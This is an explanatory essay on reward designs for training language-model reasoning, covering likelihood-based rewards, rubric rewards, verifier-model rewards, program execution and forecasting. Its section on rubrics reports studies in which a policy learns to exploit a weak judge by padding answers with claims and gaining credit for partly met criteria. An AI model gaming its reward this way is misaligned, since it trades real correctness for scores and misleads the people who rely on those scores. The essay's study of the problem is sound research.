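For example, a question describes a tired, pale patient with unusually small red blood cells, and the reference answer is "iron deficiency". If the policy gives this answer a probability of 0.2 without a chain and 0.6 after a chain about the blood test, the chain's reward is log(0.6/0.2) ≈ +1.10. If a chain instead discusses thyroid disease and lowers the probability to 0.1, its reward is log(0.1/0.2) ≈ −0.69. The policy supplies both probabilities, so only the reference answer comes from outside. This method resembles wassname's proposal for scoring book summaries.

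The logarithm matters for long answers. If each token of a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. A good chain might raise each token's probability to 0.55, which would raise the answer's to about 10⁻⁵². A reward equal to the probability would be practically zero in both cases, but the logarithm would rise by 200 × log 1.1, or about 19.

Any document can serve as the reference if the task is to predict its next word. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a model reason before guessing how a text continues, and gave it a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. One of their examples begins "Electric force grows with charge" and continues with "size". A guess of "and" would get 0, although the sentence could have continued that way and been just as true.

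Researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model to predict the tokens in 4,428 contest problems and their solutions, skipping tokens that were easy to guess. Its accuracy on the hardest tokens reached 23.8%, compared with 20.4% for the original model predicting without a chain of thought. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.1%. The training text was all mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would learn from legal or historical text.

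*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the next token as the answer and uses the difference between its log-probabilities with and without a chain of thought. The log-probability without a chain comes from a baseline model whose parameters are a slowly updated average of the policy's. The policy would drift too far from a fixed baseline for a fair comparison, while a baseline that changed as fast as the policy would shrink the difference toward zero.

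RLP raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and science tests from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it only to 30.9%. Almost all of the advantage was in science. A 12-billion-parameter model improved more, from 42.8% to 61.3%. But after the versions of that model with and without RLP had the same further training, the lead in science shrank from about 23 points to less than 6. Under another way of scoring the same science tests, the version without RLP was ahead, 66.9% to 64.8%. Ordinary later training may therefore provide much of the gain that RLP gives early on.

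### Why chains disappear on long answers

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) tested these rewards on short and long answers in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They rewarded log p(answer | question, chain) without subtracting the second term. This doesn't affect the comparison between rollouts of a question, because the second term is the same for all of them.

On contest problems with short answers, the log-probability reward worked about as well as matching the final answer when the model always chose its most probable next token. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model solved 43.3% of the problems this way with the log-probability reward and 42.7% with answer matching. When it sampled its answers at random, it solved only 34.7% with the log-probability reward, compared with 41.4% with answer matching. The log-probability reward heavily penalises giving the right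 answer a tiny probability, so the model learned to spread probability over more answers.

The results were much less encouraging on a collection of about 50,000 English proofs. The Llama model's chains shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting, and the model then predicted the proofs no better than one trained to write them without any chain. Early in training, longer chains went with lower probabilities for the reference answer, so the reward favoured shorter ones. Forcing the model to keep its chains made its predictions worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues mention earlier work in which training with a similar reward beat direct imitation on long answers, but only after about ten times as much training.

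In *Native Reasoning Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the reasoning chains long by giving difficult tokens more weight. Suppose the reference answer is "It is iron deficiency". Without a chain, the model gives "iron" a probability of 0.10 and each of the other three words 0.95. A helpful chain raises "iron" to 0.30 but makes the wording slightly less predictable, so the others fall to 0.88. The average probability drops from 0.738 to 0.735, and a reward based on it would discourage the chain. Wang and colleagues instead weight each token by the negative log of its probability without a chain, so "iron" gets a weight of 2.30 and the other words 0.05 each. The chain then raises the weighted sum of the probabilities from 0.38 to 0.83.

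Llama 3.1 8B, trained with this method on 200,000 questions with answers, averaged 56.2% on nine tests. Direct imitation of the answers gave 46.0%, and the average-probability reward, which led to short, repetitive chains, gave 50.8%. The gains were largest where working through a problem helps. Accuracy on school word problems was 76.0%, against 29.0% for direct imitation, while on PopQA, a test of factual recall, it was 31.0% against 30.3%. This would be expected if a chain can draw out the consequences of what a model knows but can't supply a missing fact.

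Nearly all of these tests have short or checkable answers, whereas Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured how well a model predicts long texts. The two results are compatible if a reasoning chain helps to determine a short answer but does little to predict the wording of a long one. The reward would then be more useful for choosing a diagnosis than for writing a legal opinion.

Differences in wording make even short answers hard to check. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) proposes rewarding the model according to how probable the reference answer becomes once the model has written its own. An answer of "low iron" could earn partial credit, but the amount depends on how closely the model itself associates that answer with the reference.

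### A predictable answer can be false

All of these rewards favour predicting what people wrote, whether or not it is true. Suppose a web page repeats the myth that humans use only 10% of their brains, and the policy gives "10" a probability of 0.5 without a chain. A chain that recalls the myth might raise this to 0.9, for a reward of +0.59, while one that correctly explains why the claim is false might lower it to 0.1, for a reward of −1.61.

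How much a model learns about a subject by predicting texts depends on the field. A court's written judgment largely settles what the law requires in that case, so a model that predicts judgments well has learned something about the law itself. A model that predicts a history textbook well has learned what its author believed about the past, which may be the best guide available but does not determine what happened.

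A chain can also raise the probability of a true answer without containing any reasoning. One that only states "The answer is iron deficiency" would do so better than most careful arguments. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Chatain and colleagues (2024) hid the question from the model that predicts the answer, so it had to rely on the chain. In their best run, accuracy on school word problems rose from 35.9% to 69.1%. Damaging the chain also hurt predictions more after training than before, which is good evidence that the predictor used the chain.

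However, a predictor can use an invalid chain. In an experiment with long additions, up to 90% of the chains contained the answer. That is natural at the end of a sum, but the reward is the same whether the model calculated the number or guessed it. For Wikipedia articles, Viteri and colleagues allowed 50 tokens of reasoning to predict the next 100, so the model could not simply write out the continuation in its chain. Accuracy rose only from 8.2% to 10.5%, still below the 16.9% that Llama typically achieves on such passages without this setup.

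### Turning a rubric into a reward

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response, each with a weight. It lets a developer reward a response that is worded quite differently from any reference answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, using a reference answer as a guide. If cⱼ is 1 when a response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the weight, the reward is

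r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ.

A short rubric for a question about a father's sudden chest pain, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used, might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the family to call an ambulance at once | 1.0 (essential) | Yes |
| Lists the symptoms to report | 0.7 (important) | No |
| Explains why speed matters | 0.3 (optional) | Yes |
| Avoids advising them to wait and see | 0.9 (pitfall) | Yes |

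The reward is 2.2/2.9, or about 0.76. Gunjal and colleagues also gave a judge model the whole rubric and asked for a single score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than adding up the weights.

In one comparison on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics by doctors, a model trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9%, while one trained with a judge that had no rubric scored 23.9%. Training with rubrics written without the reference answers gave 32.0%, and training with rubrics written by people gave 34.8%. The reference answers therefore supplied useful outside information, but even a rubric written without them helped the judge apply what it had already learned.

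### What rubrics leave out

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models then regraded the responses. The policy learned to exploit the weak judge, as happens with other judges. In medicine, the share of newly credited rubric criteria that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. Typical grading mistakes were crediting a two-part criterion when the response met only half of it and crediting a claim that the response only implied.

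Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for their rewards and, in their main experiments, for grading HealthBench. Some of their gain on HealthBench could therefore come from exploiting the judge. Exploitation is less likely to explain their relative gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, because those science questions have known answers.

A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. In the medical run with that judge, the frontier models chose the trained model over the original on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

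About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. A policy can therefore score higher by adding claims, and the trained model's responses did become longer and contain more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation. Their frontier models could also be wrong about which response is better, but their preferences reversed when they judged without the rubric, which at least shows that the rubrics omitted something important to how the same models judge responses.

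Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those responses were under the policy without the rubric. With the weak judge, this gap stopped closing at roughly the point where the scores given by the frontier models peaked, although the weak judge's scores kept rising. An intrinsic signal like this can therefore help a developer decide when to stop training, but it might stop being useful if it became the reward, as happens with agreement between rollouts.

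Other researchers make the rubric harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training and describes another method that drops some criteria at random at each step. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge to study how they lead to reward hacking.

Motwani and colleagues train Qwen3-4B to write short stories. A frozen copy of the original model compares pairs of stories on each criterion. They add a new criterion every 100 steps and give the newest one half the total weight. With a fixed rubric and absolute scores, the trained model's win rate against the original levelled off at around 55–65%. With the staged criteria and comparisons, it reached about 75% after 1,300 steps. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time.

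This is an impressive result for a model judging itself, since the training used no human labels or stronger model. But how well preference measures quality depends on the task. A story that most readers prefer is nearly always the better one, while patients could prefer a wrong diagnosis. Motwani and colleagues also report an improvement of 14.6% on HealthBench, though that test also doesn't measure qualities its rubrics leave out.

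### Another model's probabilities

In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) train a policy without reference answers or rubrics. A separate verifier model assigns a probability to each token of the policy's response, and more probable responses receive higher rewards. For example, a policy asked to translate "good evening" into French might write "bonsoir" or "bonjour". If the verifier gives these probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, the rewards are the natural logarithms, −0.11 and −3.00.

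They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, using a larger Gemma model from Google as the verifier. Two judge models preferred the trained versions to the originals in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons. A small Qwen model won 70.0% of comparisons with its original version after training with a Gemma verifier, 63.0% with itself as the verifier, and 55.8% with a verifier whose parameters were random. The verifier's learned parameters therefore contributed much of the gain, though some of it didn't depend on them.

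The mathematics also shows the limit of this method. For whole responses, the expected reward is

E[log p_verifier] = −KL(policy ‖ verifier) − H(policy),

where H is the policy's entropy. It is highest when the policy always writes the response that the verifier finds most probable. A policy can learn from a more knowledgeable verifier in this way, but the reward gives it no reason to correct the verifier's mistakes. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that the reward measures how unsurprising a response is, not whether it is correct.

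Using a separate model as the verifier helps most when it and the policy make different mistakes. But models from different developers often learn from many of the same web pages, and so from the same false claims. Suppose a policy gets 30 out of 100 questions wrong, and the verifier has learned the same wrong answer to 20 of them. Training can correct the other 10, but it will make the policy more confident in the 20 wrong answers they share. Adding more verifiers won't help if they all learned from the same pages.

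The evidence on how often this happens is limited. Four commercial models shared mistakes when checking steps, but those may be due to faulty labels. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B, yet the mix of mistake types was nearly the same for both judges. Both models come from OpenAI, so the similarity may not extend to other developers. It also doesn't show whether the judges were wrong about the same responses.

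### The world as the judge

Running a program gives feedback that doesn't depend on what anyone wrote about the program. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model set itself programming puzzles. The model wrote a short program and an input, and Python ran the program to find the output. The model then had to work out the output, an input that would produce it, or the program, given the other information.

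The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. If it solves a puzzle on a fraction s of its attempts, the model earns 1 − s for proposing that puzzle, or 0 if the solver never succeeds. Proposing a puzzle that is solved one time in eight earns 0.875. Unlike R-Zero, where a majority vote supplies the answers, this system can't reward a common mistake about what a program does.

Average accuracy on mathematics tests rose by 10.9 points for a general 7-billion-parameter model and by 15.2 points for one specialised in code, even though nobody supplied training questions or answers. However, the models had already learned a great deal from human text before this training began. Python checks only what a program does, not whether the puzzle was worth solving.

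Yang and colleagues count program execution among rewards that rest on consequences in an environment, and point out that people may still have created the environment and its rules. Other fields have consequences too, but they are usually less informative:

| Field | What might happen later | Why it is a weak check on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A court decides the case | The court may rely on other arguments, or the parties may settle |
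| Medicine | The patient recovers | Many patients recover without the right treatment |
| History | Someone finds a new document | This is rare, and nobody can arrange it |
| Writing | Readers recommend the piece | They may enjoy a bad argument |
| Science | An experiment gives the predicted result | A false theory can predict it too |

Delay is one problem, as Petropolitan pointed out about laboratory biology, and cost is another. If a test costs $100, scoring eight rollouts on each of 1,000 questions costs $800,000, while checking 8,000 sums costs almost nothing. A simulated laboratory or clinic would be faster, but Yang and colleagues caution that an artificial environment must preserve the dynamics and consequences of the real one.

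Forecasts take less work to grade because they can be compared with what happens. A common reward is the negative Brier score, −(f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average reward is highest when the forecast equals the event's true probability. If an event has a 60% chance, a forecast of 60% has an average squared error of 0.24, and a forecast of 50% has 0.25.

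That difference is much smaller than the effect of luck on any single event. It would take about 380 independent questions for the difference to reach twice its standard error. GRPO also scores all its rollouts for a question against the same outcome. If an event with a 60% chance doesn't happen, training reinforces the rollouts that gave it the lowest probability, even if their reasoning was poor. A developer can avoid waiting for outcomes by asking about past events that happened after the model's pretraining data ended, but luck affects those scores just as much.

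A good outcome may also provide very little evidence about the reasoning behind it. Suppose 92% of patients with a mild illness recover after a correct diagnosis and 90% after a wrong one. In the terms used for answer keys, α − β is 0.02, compared with 0.7 in the earlier example. Training would still favour correct diagnoses on average, but the signal would be extremely weak. A randomised trial can measure a treatment's average effect by comparing large groups of patients, but it can't establish whether a model's reasoning about one patient was valid.

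### Does skill on checkable tasks carry over?

If outside feedback is scarce in these fields, a developer might train on mathematics and hope the skill transfers. LGS's forecast depended partly on how much it does. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this transfer by training the same model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts of different kinds. Some runs used an answer checker, and others used a reward model that had learned from people's preferences between responses and never saw the correct answers.

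| Training prompts | Reward | MATH-500 (%) | HumanEval, code (%) | AlpacaEval, open-ended requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Mathematics and chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics with an answer checker greatly improved responses to open-ended requests, so some skill carried over, but chat training improved them about twice as much. A model trained elsewhere on 46 times as many checkable questions, from a wider range of subjects, didn't close the gap, scoring only 30.3% on AlpacaEval.

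Chat training, which used no answer key, raised the mathematics score nearly as much as mathematics training did. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned something about correctness from people's preferences. The base model may also have had much of the ability already, as another Qwen model did when random rewards improved its mathematics. Better formatting explains little of the gain, because the share of MATH-500 problems with reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0% after chat training.

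AlpacaEval measures which response a judge model prefers, not whether a medical or legal argument is valid. GPQA-Diamond comes closer to testing reasoning outside mathematics and code. Training on mathematics with an answer checker left GPQA-Diamond accuracy unchanged at 43.4%, while chat training raised it to 49.0%. However, chat training with two smaller reward models gave 41.9% and 42.9%, so the apparent advantage of chat training may be due to chance.

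Other results are also mixed. The model that Dong and colleagues trained on mathematical text improved modestly, from 36.1% to 39.0%, on SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level subjects. But Motwani and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between models' performance on checkable and open-ended tasks has widened as developers have scaled up reinforcement learning on the checkable ones.

Developers can combine different rewards for closed and open questions instead of relying on transfer alone. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which checking answers to closed questions and using rubrics for open ones worked better than either reward alone. Yin and colleagues found a trade-off in a similar mixture, which used the answer checker for the mathematics half and the reward model for the chat half. It scored 81.0% on MATH-500, the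 best of any run, but 46.5% on AlpacaEval, below the 54.0% from using the reward model for both halves.
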